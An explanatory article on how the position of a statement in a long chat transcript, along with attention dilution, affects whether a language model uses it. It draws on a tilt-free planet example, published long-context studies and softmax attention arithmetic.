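# Position effects and context dilution in long interrogations of language models

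## What does a long interrogation ask a language model to remember?

A language model is a computer program that has learned from a very large body of text how to continue a text. Most people use one through a chat system, where they type a question and the model writes an answer. One good answer is weak evidence that the model understands the subject, so people who want to find out how well it does ask a series of follow-up questions, called an interrogation. An interrogation can run to dozens of turns, each made up of one question and its answer. The transcript is everything the questioner and the model have written so far.

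As the transcript grows, the model can lose or misuse information from an early turn, and the resulting error can look just like a failure to understand. Researchers have described two relevant effects. A position effect is a change in accuracy caused only by where the needed statement appears in the text. The second effect involves attention, the weight a model puts on each piece of earlier text as it writes. Context dilution is the fall in a needed statement's share of attention as other text is added around it.

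### Why people ask follow-up questions

Questioning people to probe what they know goes back to ancient Greece. *Resurrecting Socrates in the Age of AI* (2025), a plan for a study of an AI tutor, recounts how Socratic questioning began as cross-examination and later became a cooperative search. An interrogation of a language model is closer to cross-examination. In *Computing machinery and intelligence*, Turing (1950) applied questioning to machines. He replaced the question "Can machines think?" with a game of questions and answers because the original question depended on the everyday meaning of its words.

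Researchers who test models today often have the same distrust of a single answer. *Can Language Models Pass Software Testing Certification Exams?* (2026) gave models a professional exam with a pass mark of 65%, then reworded the questions without changing their meaning and compared the scores, to see whether the models knew the principles or only the answers available online. *Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models* (2025) automated the follow-up questions. It gave a model a question about a concept and asked for further questions that would show whether someone "truly understands" the concept. Models then wrote answers to these, planted subtle errors in some of the answers, and judged the results.

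A change of conditions is a harder test than a change of wording. For example, any model can reproduce a decent textbook explanation of why Earth has seasons. So at turn 3 the questioner makes a stipulation (a condition the model has to hold to later) that the planet under discussion has no axial tilt and a strongly elliptical orbit. The conversation moves on to climates, calendars and tides, and at turn 40 the questioner asks when summer falls in each hemisphere.

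Earth's tilt leans one hemisphere towards the Sun while the other leans away, so their summers come half a year apart. Without tilt, both hemispheres get the same sunlight on any given day, and only the planet's changing distance from its star can make seasons. Light weakens with the square of distance, so a planet whose orbit has eccentricity e (0 for a circle, close to 1 for a very stretched ellipse) receives ((1 + e)/(1 − e))² times as much light at its nearest point as at its farthest. That ratio is only 1.07 for Earth, where e is about 0.017, but about 3.4 for a planet with e = 0.3. On an untilted planet, summer therefore comes to both hemispheres at the same time, at the closest approach or a little after it.

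A model that has lost the stipulation gives the standard answer for Earth, with summer from June to August in the north and from December to February in the south. It may even add that distance from the Sun has nothing to do with it, which is the usual correction of a common mistake about Earth but is false for this planet. To the questioner this looks like recitation without understanding, and it may be. But the model may also be able to reason about orbits and have lost one sentence from turn 3.

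### What the model receives at each turn

Models read and write text in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. OpenAI estimates that a token is roughly four characters or three quarters of an English word, so 100 tokens make about 75 words. The ratio is approximate because the same word can split differently depending on its spelling, capitalization and the text around it.

The context is the text available to the model when it produces an answer, and the context window is the largest number of tokens the context can hold, including the answer in progress. Anthropic's developer guide *Context windows* lists a window of a million tokens for recent models such as Claude Fable 5.2 and 200,000 for many older ones.

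A language model starts afresh at every turn of a chat, so the software normally keeps the conversation continuous by sending the whole transcript again with each new question. *Multi-round Conversation*, by the Chinese developer DeepSeek, gives a plain example in which a user asks for the highest mountain in the world, gets Mount Everest, and then asks "What is the second?" The server has kept no record of the first round, so the second request has to contain the first question, the answer about Everest and the new question, in that order, because the new question makes no sense without the earlier exchange.

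OpenAI's *Conversation state* likewise describes each request as independent. OpenAI can store a conversation on its own servers so that the developer doesn't have to resend the history, but it still counts the earlier tokens as input and charges for them.

So a chat model remembers mostly by reading. The stipulation about the planet is a line near the top of a document that the model receives again at every turn from 4 to 40. Each time, the model has to find that line and apply it.

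### What may be missing from the context

The transcript the questioner sees can differ from the text in the model's context. For example, many current models write out hidden reasoning before they answer. According to OpenAI, this reasoning can take from a few hundred to tens of thousands of tokens, depending on the problem.

Providers and models differ in how they handle that text at the next turn. OpenAI's models before GPT-5.6 leave out reasoning from earlier turns by default, while the GPT-5.6 models include it. Anthropic made a similar change. Claude Opus models from 4.5 on, Sonnet models from 4.6 on, Haiku 5.5 and all the Fable and Mythos models keep earlier reasoning by default, while the system strips it out for older models. DeepSeek's *Thinking Mode* leaves it out unless the model has called a tool (an outside program, such as a weather service) along the way. For Google's Gemini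 models, *Thought signatures* describes an encrypted form of the reasoning, which the developer should return unchanged with the rest of the history.

Even a model that normally keeps its reasoning can lose it. According to Anthropic's *Preserved thinking*, the reasoning is lost when a conversation moves to a model that cannot read it. Claude Opus 5.5, for example, cannot read the reasoning of Claude Fable 5.1. The questioner may not have made the switch, since a fallback system can bring in another model after a refusal. The request goes through without an error, and the new model answers without the earlier reasoning.

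In the planet example, the model might work out in its hidden reasoning at turn 3 that the two hemispheres must share their seasons, but write only that it will assume no tilt. If that reasoning stays in the context, the model can use it to answer the question at turn 40; otherwise it has to derive the answer again from the stipulation. Similarly, when a questioner asks how the model arrived at an earlier answer, a model that no longer has its reasoning can only reconstruct it from the visible text. A poor reconstruction is therefore not good evidence that the original reasoning was poor.

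The other difference arises in very long conversations, when the system replaces old turns with a summary. Providers call this compaction. In Anthropic's version, Claude writes the summary, and *Compaction overview* advises developers to supply their own instructions when the default summary "drops something a later turn needs". A condition that the questioner set at turn 3 and has not mentioned since could easily be dropped. In OpenAI's version, compaction starts once the token count passes a threshold that the developer sets, and an encrypted item carries the earlier material forward. People cannot read that item, so a questioner cannot check whether it still contains the condition.

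This can also happen to ordinary chat users. According to Anthropic's *How large is the context window on paid Claude plans?*, Claude summarises earlier messages when a conversation nears the limit, if the user has a paid plan with code execution switched on. Some chat interfaces instead drop the oldest messages as new ones arrive. The defaults differ even between models from the same company, so a questioner has to check the current documentation for the exact model under test.

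### How fast the transcript grows

The length of a transcript is easy to estimate. Let S be the number of tokens in the opening instructions, n the number of turns, and q and a the average number of tokens in a question and in an answer. The length after n turns is then

L = S + n(q + a).

If an interrogation has no opening instructions and each turn has a 60-token question and a 400-token answer, forty turns come to 40 × 460 = 18,400 tokens, or nearly 14,000 English words. The questioner wrote 2,400 of those tokens, and the model wrote the other 16,000, or 87% of the transcript.

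The formula also gives the position of the stipulation. The first two turns take up 920 tokens, so if turn 3's question is of average length, it occupies tokens 921 to 980. When the model begins its fortieth answer, the 40 questions and 39 earlier answers total 18,000 tokens. The stipulation is a third of one percent of that text. It begins about 5% of the way in, and some 17,000 tokens follow it.

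Real conversations grow in much the same way. In *Do LLMs Benefit From Their Own Words?*, Huang, Choshen and colleagues (2026) plotted context length by round and found that it rises linearly when the system keeps the whole conversation.

The 18,400 tokens take up less than 2% of a million-token window and about 9% of a 200,000-token one. Neither window has overflowed, and a system that summarises only near the limit would not have started, so the stipulation is still in the context word for word. If the model answers as though the stipulation were missing, a full window is not the cause.

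Hidden reasoning can change this picture a great deal. Where the system keeps it, the formula needs another term, r, for the average number of reasoning tokens per turn:

L = S + n(q + a + r).

At 2,000 reasoning tokens a turn, the same forty turns total 98,400 tokens. At 10,000, they total 418,400 and pass 200,000 during turn 20. Many older Claude models have a context window of 200,000 tokens, and OpenAI's sample code starts compaction at that length. The visible transcript is still 18,400 tokens long, so in the second case a questioner who counts only the words on the screen would underestimate the context by a factor of more than 20. S is also rarely zero, because it includes the provider's standing instructions and any tool descriptions.

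### Three kinds of follow-up question

How much of this text a model needs depends on the question. It needs none of it to answer a self-contained follow-up such as "What is axial tilt?", which has the same answer at turn 40 as at turn 1. A follow-up that depends on a stipulation, like the one about summer, requires a particular statement by the questioner. Other follow-ups depend on the model's own earlier words, as when the questioner says, "At turn 12 you told me that the planet's year has one hot season. Does that fit what you have just said about its poles?"

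Huang and colleagues used a language model to sort user turns from logs of real chats and found that 36.4% were self-contained. Many of the others needed only the exchange directly before them. They also separated follow-ups that depend on the user's earlier turns from those that depend on the model's. In one chat, a user asks for a design for home storage drives and then corrects the specifications, and a model could answer using only the user's turns. In another, a user asks for references and then complains that "the second one is not working", which can't be understood without the list the model gave.

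These figures come from people who wanted code, essays or advice. Someone testing for understanding deliberately builds on earlier turns, so the share of self-contained questions in an interrogation is probably lower, though we can't infer an exact number.

The possible causes of a wrong answer depend on the kind of question. A lost statement cannot explain a wrong answer to a self-contained question, although the surrounding text may still have distracted the model. If the model gets the question about summer wrong, it may have lost an earlier statement. Errors on questions about the model's own words are harder to interpret, because those words may themselves have been wrong. A model that builds on its own mistake from turn 12 will give a wrong answer at turn 40 even though it has lost nothing.

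### Three kinds of failure

Suppose, then, that the model gives Earth's summers for the tilt-free planet. Three different things may have gone wrong.

In a retrieval failure, the model does not recover the earlier statement that the question depends on. If the questioner asks what they agreed about the planet's axis, the model gives Earth's tilt of about 23 degrees or says they didn't agree on anything.

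In a use failure, the model can repeat the earlier statement correctly but does not apply it in a long context. Here it reports that the planet has no tilt but still puts the two summers half a year apart. This case is the most likely to mislead a questioner, because the model seems not to understand what the condition implies. The same model may apply the condition correctly when it appears right next to the question.

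In a conceptual failure, the model answers wrongly even when it is given only the question and the statement needed to answer it. Here, the model cannot infer "the same summer everywhere" from "no tilt". Only this kind of failure counts directly against its understanding of the seasons.

You cannot tell from the answer at turn 40 which of these happened, because all of them can produce the same sentence about June and December. Telling them apart takes further questions, some in a new conversation. They can also occur together. A model that does not understand seasons may also have lost the stipulation, and then reminding it of the tilt will not help. If compaction removed the stipulation before turn 40, the result still counts as a retrieval failure by the definition above, although no model could have recovered a sentence that was no longer in its context.

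## Does it matter where in the context a statement stands?

Position often matters, but the pattern is less regular than one well-known result suggests. In *Lost in the Middle*, Liu, Lin and colleagues (2023) put the passage a model needed at different positions in an otherwise unchanged text. Models used it best near the start or the end and worst in between, so accuracy plotted against position looked like a U. Psychologists find a similar curve when people recall a list. They call the advantage of the first items primacy and the advantage of the last items recency.

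Later experiments with longer texts and newer models have produced several other curves, some of them flat. At turn 40, the stipulation about the tilt-free planet begins about 5% of the way into the transcript. That position is good on some of these curves and the worst on others.

### The 2023 experiment

Liu and colleagues took 2,655 questions that people had typed into Google, each answered by a paragraph of Wikipedia. They gave a model each question with 10, 20 or 30 short Wikipedia passages, only one of which contained the answer. The others were the passages without the answer that a search program rated most relevant, so a model could not pick out the right one by topic alone. The researchers then changed only the order of the passages.

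"Lost in the Middle" also tested each model under two reference conditions. With no passages, GPT-3.5-Turbo answered 56.1% of the questions correctly from what it had learned in training. With only the passage containing the answer, it answered 88.3% correctly. When that passage was mixed with others, accuracy varied by more than 20 percentage points depending on its position. At the worst positions among 20 or 30 passages, the model did worse than with no passages at all. Since it could usually answer correctly from the passage alone, most of these errors can't be explained by a failure to understand it.

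A larger context window did not help. The versions of GPT-3.5-Turbo with windows of about 4,000 and 16,000 tokens had almost identical curves wherever the text fitted into both. Model size did affect the curve's shape. The smallest Llama-2 model, with 7 billion parameters, showed only a recency effect, while the versions with 13 and 70 billion showed the full U-shaped curve.

The second task tested little besides lookup. A model received 75, 140 or 300 pairs of random character strings and had to return the string paired with a given key. Claude-1.3 did this almost perfectly at every length. Most of the other models did worst when the pair was in the middle, and the 16,000-token version of GPT-3.5-Turbo had a worst-case accuracy of 45.6% with 300 pairs.

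Liu and colleagues then put the question both before and after the data. These models process text from left to right, so a question that comes only at the end cannot affect how they process the data before it. With the key also stated first, every model became nearly perfect at lookup, and the 16,000-token GPT-3.5-Turbo rose from 45.6% to 100%. The same change had little effect on the Wikipedia questions. Accuracy rose slightly when the answer was at the very beginning and fell slightly elsewhere.

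An interrogation always has the less favourable order. The model reads the stipulation at turn 3 but doesn't see the question about summer until turn 40.

### Longer texts and fuller windows

The Wikipedia questions came with a few thousand tokens of text. With much longer inputs, the U-shaped pattern became harder to find. *Counting-Stars* (2024), a test that scatters several pieces of evidence through a long text, did not strongly confirm the pattern in models such as GPT-4 Turbo, and errors on the test did not cluster in the middle.

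*HELMET* (Yen, Gao and colleagues, 2024), a large set of long-context tests, placed the needed item at six evenly spaced depths in inputs of up to 128,000 tokens. Models generally did best with the most recent text. On long inputs they often did better with an item in the middle than with one at the start, contrary to the U-shaped pattern. Some models, including Llama-3 and Llama-3.2, still tended to do better with items at the start. *MMLongBench* (2025) found a similar split among models that read images as well as text. At 128,000 tokens, one did best with material at the very beginning and another with material at the very end.

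Veseli, Chibane and colleagues (2025), in *Positional Biases Shift as Inputs Approach Context Window Limits*, offered an explanation for the disagreement. They measured length as a share of the window:

relative length = tokens in the input / tokens in the context window.

The study put the needed text at the beginning, middle or end of the input, and padded the input to fill between 6% and 100% of the context window. It defined primacy as how much higher accuracy was with the text at the beginning than in the middle, and recency as how much higher it was with the text at the end than in the middle. Accuracy follows a U-shaped curve only if both differences are positive.

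Across six open-weight models (models whose parameters anyone can download), the U-shaped position effect was strongest when the input filled no more than half the context window. Beyond that, the advantage of information at the end held steady, but the advantage of information at the start shrank and, on simple retrieval questions, became a disadvantage. In a full window, models could do best with information at the end, less well with the middle, and worst with the start. This would explain why earlier studies disagreed, since some had filled a small part of the window and others most of it.

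This explanation fits those six models well, but their windows ranged from 8,000 to 128,000 tokens, so we can't assume that a model with a million-token window changes its behaviour at 500,000. The length of the texts a model saw in training may matter more than the advertised window. *Do New Attention Mechanisms Actually Fix Attention Sinks at Million-Token Context?* (Rizwan, Salam and Uddin, 2026) reports that in four toy models, the stronger end of the context switched from the opening to the most recent text once inputs exceeded the training length. These models had about a million parameters, which makes them a weak guide to commercial ones. But Rizwan and colleagues also point out that the technical report on Kimi K3, which has a million-token window, gives benchmark scores and not measurements of how accuracy depends on position.

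Veseli and colleagues also tested whether position affects finding a statement or reasoning with it. Each of their 400 items had two true-or-false questions. One sentence in the text answered the first, and the second required combining that sentence with others. When a model got the first question wrong, it got the second right 35% to 52% of the time, which is no better than guessing. When it got the first right, it got the second right 72% to 82% of the time, and accuracy then depended much less on position, for some models hardly at all. So position seems to affect mainly whether a model finds the statement, though some right answers to the first question could have been lucky guesses.

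### Newer models

The most useful comparison of commercial models is by Ebrahimzadeh and Salili (2026), in *Not All Needles Are Found*. They inserted invented facts into Balzac's *La Comédie humaine*, so that models could not answer from what they already knew, and varied the depth of the facts and the length of the text. Gemini 2.5 Flash and DeepSeek V3.2 were nearly perfect at repeating the facts from every depth. GPT-5 mini dropped to about 80% when the facts were halfway through. Claude Haiku 4.5 was much more accurate when the facts were near the beginning or end than when they were in the middle, where its accuracy on questions that required an inference fell to nearly 50%. However, it averaged only 58.5% on such questions over all depths and lengths, so position accounts for a small part of its errors.

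These curves average over inputs that filled from 10% to 100% of each model's capacity. For Claude Haiku 4.5, that range is 17,500 to 175,000 tokens, so the planet transcript, at 18,000, is about as long as the shortest text in its test. With a prompt that included an instruction to say when the answer was not in the text, GPT-5 mini missed many more facts from the middle of the text onwards once the input passed 60% of its capacity. A questioner who opens with "say so if you don't know" may therefore get more "I don't know" answers late in an interrogation, including about things the transcript contains.

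Two other studies from 2026 used lengths closer to that of the planet transcript, and they disagree about the start. *Context Shapes LLMs Retrieval-Augmented Fact-Checking Effectiveness* (2026) had five models check claims against evidence placed in prompts of 2,000 to 16,000 tokens. Accuracy was generally higher with the evidence near the beginning or the end, much as in 2023. Xia (2026), in *Diagnosing Evidence Utilization in Long-Context and Retrieval-Augmented Language Models*, went to 32,000 tokens and measured how much of the benefit of a piece of evidence survives in a long text:

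share recovered = (score with the long text − score with no evidence) / (score with the evidence alone − score with no evidence).

In the 2023 GPT-3.5-Turbo results, for example, giving the model only the right passage raised its score from 56.1% to 88.3%, a gain of 32.2 points. A score of 72.2% with a long text would recover half of that gain, and a score below 56.1% would make the recovered share negative. In Xia's test, three open-weight models recovered most of the gain when the evidence was in the final tenth of the text, and little when it was early or in the middle. A statement 5% of the way into the text would be well placed in the fact-checking study but badly placed in Xia's test.

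The difference may lie in the models, because training can change how position affects accuracy. *LongCrafter* (2026) presents a method for producing long-context training examples. Models trained on these examples found the right document among 20 almost perfectly at all five positions tested. The same base models trained on other data got worse as the document moved later, with accuracy falling to about 71% for one and 40% for another. Those models favoured the start, the opposite of the general tendency in *HELMET*. *Lost in the Middle* (2025), which shares its main title with the 2023 paper, likewise found that training tasks which need early information produce primacy, and tasks which need recent information produce recency.

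These tests ask for a fact, and the wording of the question helps the model find it. None of them uses a stipulation, which is more like a standing rule that the model has to apply without a reminder. *Instruction Adherence in Coding Agent Configuration Files* (2026) placed such rules at five positions in a configuration file, which holds instructions for a coding program, and detected no effect of position. Chance alone would produce a U at least as strong as the observed one in 94% of such experiments. This is only a hint that stipulations may depend less on position than facts do, because the data could not rule out a small U and a configuration file is not a conversation.

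### Topic changes in a conversation

A model can also make the opposite mistake and apply an early statement where it no longer belongs. Suppose the questioner stops discussing the invented planet at turn 20 and asks when summer falls in Australia. A model that still assumes no axial tilt will get this wrong, and it will again look as if it does not understand seasons.

Sinha, Steck and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Continuity*, joined the openings of unrelated conversations to create sudden changes of topic. At each turn they asked ten models whether the user had changed the subject and which earlier messages were relevant. No earlier messages were relevant after a change, but on factual conversations Llama 3.1 8B still listed some at 88% of the changes, GPT-4o mini at 45% and GPT-4o at 0.2%. Some models did this even when they had recognised the change. OpenAI's o3 made almost no errors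 on factual conversations but listed old messages at 31% of the changes in personal chat. Announcing the change with a phrase such as "switching gears" improved detection for every model, so a questioner who drops a stipulation should say so.

Sinha and colleagues also varied the turn at which the topic changed, from the 2nd to the 20th, and reported a position bias in which later changes were harder to detect. Detection declined more steeply for models that do not reason before answering. The rate of wrongly listed messages fluctuated without a clear trend. The bias therefore concerns where the new topic starts, and it doesn't show whether models prefer early, middle or late turns when they look back.

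Part of the decline may also come from the way they scored detection. Their measure, F1, combines three counts:

F1 = 2 × hits / (2 × hits + false alarms + misses).

Each conversation has one change of topic, and a later change means more ordinary turns before it. With 4 ordinary turns, a model that catches 90% of changes and raises a false alarm at 5% of ordinary turns would have an F1 of 1.8 / (1.8 + 0.2 + 0.1), or about 0.86. With 20, its F1 would fall to 1.8 / (1.8 + 1.0 + 0.1), or about 0.62, even though it is no worse at any single turn. If the score covers all the turns in a conversation, as its definition implies, some of the reported decline comes from these extra false alarms.

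### Which turns are at risk?

Nothing in a conversation keeps its relative position. Every statement starts out at the end of the context and drifts towards the start as the transcript grows. With turns of equal length and no opening instructions, a statement from turn s stands at roughly

depth = (s − 1) / n

when the model answers at turn n, where 0 is the start of the context and 1 is the end. The approximation is poor for the first few turns but good after that. A statement from turn 20 is near the end at turn 21 and almost exactly in the middle at turn 40. The stipulation from turn 3 passed through the middle at about turn 5, when the whole transcript was under 2,000 tokens long, and has been moving towards the start ever since.

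The turns most at risk at turn 40 therefore depend on the model's curve:

| Where accuracy is best | Example | Turns most at risk | Stipulation from turn 3 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Start and end | Claude Haiku 4.5 (Ebrahimzadeh and Salili) | Around turn 20 | Fairly safe |
| End | Three open-weight models at 32,000 tokens (Xia) | All but the last few | At risk |
| Start | Models trained on some other data sets (*LongCrafter*) | The most recent | Safe |
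| No clear difference | Gemini 2.5 Flash, DeepSeek V3.2 (Ebrahimzadeh and Salili) | None in particular | As safe as any other |

The same wrong answer about summer is therefore weaker evidence of a conceptual failure in a model of the second type than in one of the fourth. Curves for small or older models don't establish which type a current flagship model belongs to, so a questioner who needs to know has to test that model.

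Even for a model with a U-shaped position curve, calling the stipulation "fairly safe" assumes that it is near the start. If the provider's standing instructions take up 5,000 tokens, the stipulation begins 26% of the way in. If the context were divided into 20 equal passages, it would be in the sixth, well away from the favoured first position.

Hidden reasoning can also change the risk. In a 200,000-token window, the visible transcript alone stays far below the halfway point, where Veseli and colleagues saw primacy fade. If 2,000 tokens of reasoning are also kept per turn, the context passes that point at turn 42. A model that has retained the stipulation for forty turns could then start to lose it, if the threshold applies to that model.

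Some questions depend on two earlier statements. The questioner might set the tilt at turn 3 and the length of the year at turn 20, then ask at turn 40 how many days pass between one summer and the next. Baker, Raut and colleagues (2024), in *Lost in the Middle, and In-Between*, tested questions that required two to four documents out of 20. Models from the GPT-3.5 period generally did better when the needed documents were next to each other than when other documents separated them. If newer models behave the same way, a model could correctly answer separate questions about the tilt and the year and still fail the question that combines them.

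## Why do position and crowding affect what a model uses?

When the model answers at turn 40, the stipulation about the planet's tilt shares the context with almost 18,000 other tokens. The model divides a fixed total of attention among them, so added text tends to reduce the stipulation's share, wherever it appears. Position effects need a further explanation, and researchers have proposed several mechanisms. Some favour early text and others recent text, and no single one accounts for all the position curves that different models show.

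### How a model divides its attention

A language model represents each token as a long list of numbers, which it revises in a series of steps called layers. In each layer, components called attention heads carry information from one token to another. When the model produces the next word of an answer, each head uses the latest token's list to compute a query, which works roughly like a search term. For every token in the context, the head also computes a key, which works like a label, and a value, which is the information that token can pass on.

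The head scores each token by how well its key matches the query. A function called softmax then turns the scores into shares:

share of a token = e^(its score) / (sum of e^(score) over all tokens),

where e is about 2.718. The shares are always positive and add up to 1. The head's output is the average of all the values, weighted by these shares, so a token with a share of 0.9 largely determines the output.

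### How added text dilutes attention

Suppose that one token carries the needed information and scores d points higher than each of N other tokens, which all have the same score s. Its share is

e^(s + d) / (e^(s + d) + N e^s) = 1 / (1 + N e^(−d)).

With d = 10, each of the other tokens gets about 1/22,000 of the needed token's weight. A thousand of them have little effect, but a million together have 45 times the needed token's weight. The table shows the result at four lengths. The third column adds a rival statement, simplified to one token with the same score as the needed one. The last column gives the lead that would keep the needed token's share at 0.96.

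| Other tokens (N) | Share with d = 10 | Share with one equal rival | Lead needed for a share of 0.96 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1,000 | 0.96 | 0.49 | 10.0 |
| 18,000 (planet transcript, turn 40) | 0.55 | 0.35 | 12.9 |
| 32,000 | 0.41 | 0.29 | 13.5 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.02 | 0.02 | 16.9 |

On the same assumptions, the stipulation's share is 0.94 at turn 4, when the context holds 1,440 tokens. If the system also keeps 2,000 tokens of hidden reasoning per turn, the context at turn 40 is 96,000 tokens long and the share falls to 0.19.

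Solving the formula for d gives

d = ln N + ln(share / (1 − share)).

The share stays constant only if the lead grows with the logarithm of N, by about 2.3 points for every tenfold increase in length. This growth is slow, so a model could offset the dilution if its scores became somewhat sharper in long texts.

A rival token that matches the query as well as the needed token does receives as much attention as 22,000 ordinary tokens. In a short context, it cuts the needed token's share almost exactly in half. In a very long one, it makes little difference to that share, because the ordinary tokens receive nearly all the attention. But at any length, the rival and the needed token receive equal attention, so the head passes on both answers with equal weight. In the planet transcript, the rival could be a remark by the model at turn 15 that Earth's axis tilts by 23 degrees.

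### How far the formula holds

Veličković, Perivolaropoulos and colleagues (2024) proved a more general version that does not require equal scores in *Softmax is not Enough (for Sharp Size Generalisation)*. If the gap between the highest and lowest score never exceeds δ, no token among n can have a share greater than e^δ / n. They also showed that the gap is limited in this way in standard models with a fixed vocabulary. Every share must therefore shrink towards zero as the text grows, an effect they call dispersion.

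A single attention head trained to find the largest item in sets of up to 16 was 98.6% accurate with 16 items, 53.8% with 1,024 and 12.4% with 16,384.

The length at which dispersion starts to matter depends on δ, so the theorem does not fix it. Veličković and colleagues gave Google's small Gemma models a file of about 4,000 tokens and measured an average gap of 5.7 to 5.8 per head. With a gap of 5.8, no token can get more than about 8% of a head's attention at that length. The widest gap was 14.8 in the smaller model and 32.7 in the larger one, so the lead of 10 in the worked example is high for a typical head but not for the sharpest ones. If one token led all the others by 32.7, it would take more than 100 trillion tokens to push its share below half.

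In *Overcoming a Theoretical Limitation of Self-Attention*, Chiang and Cholak (2022) found the same logarithm in a simpler task, deciding whether a string of zeros and ones starts with a 1. In a one-layer network they analysed, the other symbols can outweigh the first unless its lead exceeds the logarithm of the string's length. Networks trained on strings of about 10 symbols did little better than guessing on strings of 1,000. Chiang and Cholak then multiplied all attention scores by the logarithm of the length. In the formula above, this replaces N e^(−d) with N^(1 − d), which no longer grows with N if d is at least 1. With that change, the networks had perfect accuracy on the long strings, whatever length they had trained on.

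Real models are more complicated than the formula because they have many heads in each layer, a statement usually spans several tokens, and the other tokens' scores vary widely. A small share of attention can also be enough for a correct answer. Chiang and Cholak built a network by hand in which the irrelevant symbols contribute nothing to the output, and it answers correctly at every length, though with less confidence as the input grows. So a share of 0.55 does not mean that the model gets 55% of its answers right. However, *Length Is Cheap, Competition Is Not* (Liu, 2026) found in tests on small models that the attention left on the needed statement predicted errors much better than length did.

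### Why early text can have an advantage

In a chat model, each token can use information only from itself and earlier tokens. This restriction, called causal masking, creates a bias towards early tokens that grows with each layer.

Suppose a text has three tokens, and every head spreads its attention evenly over the current token and those before it. After one layer, the first token's representation is unchanged, the second's is half first token and half second, and the third's is an equal mixture of all three. In the next layer, the third token averages these three representations. Because the first token is present in all of them, its influence on the result is 11/18, or 61%, against 28% for the second token and 11% for the third.

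Wu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *On the Emergence of Position Bias in Transformers*, proved that with enough layers of this kind the first token's influence approaches 100%, even when attention isn't evenly spread. They also trained small networks on data in which the answer was equally likely to be anywhere, and found that deeper networks favoured early items more. This explanation predicts only primacy, so it cannot account for a U-shaped curve by itself.

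Attention sinks are another possible source of primacy. A sink is a token that receives a large share of attention regardless of its meaning, and it is usually the first token in the context. A common explanation is that softmax shares must add up to 1, so attention has to go somewhere even when a head finds nothing relevant. Wu and colleagues cite experiments in which replacing softmax with a function that allows shares of zero weakened sinks. They argue that causal masking determines where sinks form. When other researchers let every token attend to a whole opening passage, all the tokens in that passage became sinks.

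It is less clear that sinks help a model use early statements. In many models the first token only marks the start of the text, and attention to it leaves less for the stipulation and everything else. We should therefore expect sinks to produce primacy in measurements of attention, but not necessarily in accuracy.

### Why recent text can have an advantage

Wu and colleagues' theory leaves out residual connections, which nearly all language models have. A residual connection adds each layer's result to a token's existing list of numbers instead of replacing the list, so some of the last token's own information reaches the output directly, however many layers there are.

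In *Lost in the Middle at Birth*, Chowdhury (2026) added these connections to the theory and obtained an advantage at both ends of the input. Chowdhury then measured how strongly a small change to each of 2,048 input tokens affected the output of a 24-layer model with random parameters. The first tokens and the last one had by far the most influence. The model had not yet been trained, so training cannot have caused this pattern. After training, the most influential positions had about 1,000 times as much influence as the least influential ones, up from about 100 times.

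This is good evidence that the design of these models contributes to the bias, but it only partly explains recency. In Chowdhury's formula, influence falls steadily from the first token to the second-to-last, and only the last token gets the boost, so a statement in the final tenth of the text would gain nothing from it. In the trained model, the advantage extended over the final 10% to 15%, so the model must have learned this wider advantage.

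Herasimchyk, Labryga and colleagues (2026), in *A Structural Theory of Position Bias in Transformers*, tested a similar theory on trained models with 3 billion to 176 billion parameters. They measured how strongly each layer relied on its residual connection, used that to predict each position's influence, and compared the predictions with the measured influence. To match the measurements, the predicted influence would have to move an average of 62% of the text's length under the theory without residual connections and 9% under theirs.

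Most of these measurements used texts of only 256 tokens. Both studies also measured influence, not correct answers, and Herasimchyk and colleagues leave the link to accuracy for future work. That link can't be very strong, since some recent models repeat facts from anywhere in a long text almost perfectly.

Position encodings are another possible explanation for recency. Attention scores contain no information about word order unless the designers add it, and some common ways of adding it weaken attention to distant tokens. The simplest, ALiBi, subtracts a penalty from each score in proportion to distance. With a penalty of 0.001 per token, a statement 17,000 tokens back would lose 17 points, more than the lead of 10 in the worked example. Models with ALiBi use different penalties in different heads, so some heads can attend to much more distant text than others.

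Rotary encoding, or RoPE, is now more common. It rotates each query and key by an angle that depends on its position, so the score depends on the distance between them. This tends to lower the scores of distant tokens too, but more gently. In the small networks that Wu and colleagues trained, both encodings shifted the preference towards recent items, and ALiBi shifted it more.

The experiment on an untrained model does not rule out RoPE as a cause in trained models, because the encoding can only matter once a model has learned something. Chowdhury objects that the untrained model had almost the same curve with and without RoPE, but this was bound to happen, since random queries and keys stay just as random when rotated.

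A related explanation is that long distances between tokens are rare in training. A text of L tokens contains L − k pairs of tokens that are k apart. A training text of 32,000 tokens has 31,000 pairs at a distance of 1,000 but only 1,000 pairs at a distance of 31,000, and most training texts are shorter than 32,000 tokens. A model therefore gets much less practice at linking a question to a statement far behind it. This predicts recency, especially in long inputs, and would fit the finding by Veseli and colleagues that the advantage of early text fades as the window fills.

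In a direct test of distance, Liu hid neutral filler from a small model's attention but kept the position numbers unchanged, so the needed statement stayed as far from the question as before. At 32,000 tokens, accuracy fell to about 50%, which Liu attributes to long gaps in position that did not occur in the model's training. With the filler visible, accuracy was 96% to 99% at the same distance. So this model could handle the distance itself, but failed when there was nothing to attend to in between, which does not happen in an ordinary transcript.

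The content of the training data also matters. Wu and colleagues' networks developed a U-shaped accuracy curve only when they had a position encoding and the answers in their training data were concentrated at the two ends. If ordinary training text also puts much of what a model needs at the beginning and in the most recent lines, training would reinforce both primacy and recency.

### Two corrections as tests

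If one of these mechanisms causes the errors, changing it should change the accuracy curve. Two groups tried this in 2024, in papers that share the main title *Found in the Middle*.

Hsieh, Chuang and colleagues (2024), in *Found in the Middle*, worked directly on attention. They repeated the 2023 test with 20 Wikipedia passages and found that passages at the beginning and end received the most attention even after the researchers had shuffled them. They treated the attention on a passage as the sum of two parts:

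attention = relevance + position bias.

To estimate the position bias, the researchers put the same dummy passage at each position in turn and recorded how much attention it received. They then subtracted this amount from the attention each real passage received at that position to estimate the passage's relevance. When the right passage was in the middle, it was among the three passages with the most raw attention only 21% of the time, compared with 15% for three passages picked at random. After the subtraction, it was in the top three 68% of the time. The model's attention did reflect the passage's relevance, but the position bias obscured it.

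Hsieh and colleagues then redistributed the model's attention according to the corrected estimates. Accuracy with the answer in the middle rose by 6 to 15 percentage points, and the corrected model did better in 22 of 24 comparisons. Because changing the attention changed the accuracy, the result shows that biased attention causes some of the errors, rather than just being correlated with them. The paper leaves open whether the bias comes from the model's design, the training data or the training process.

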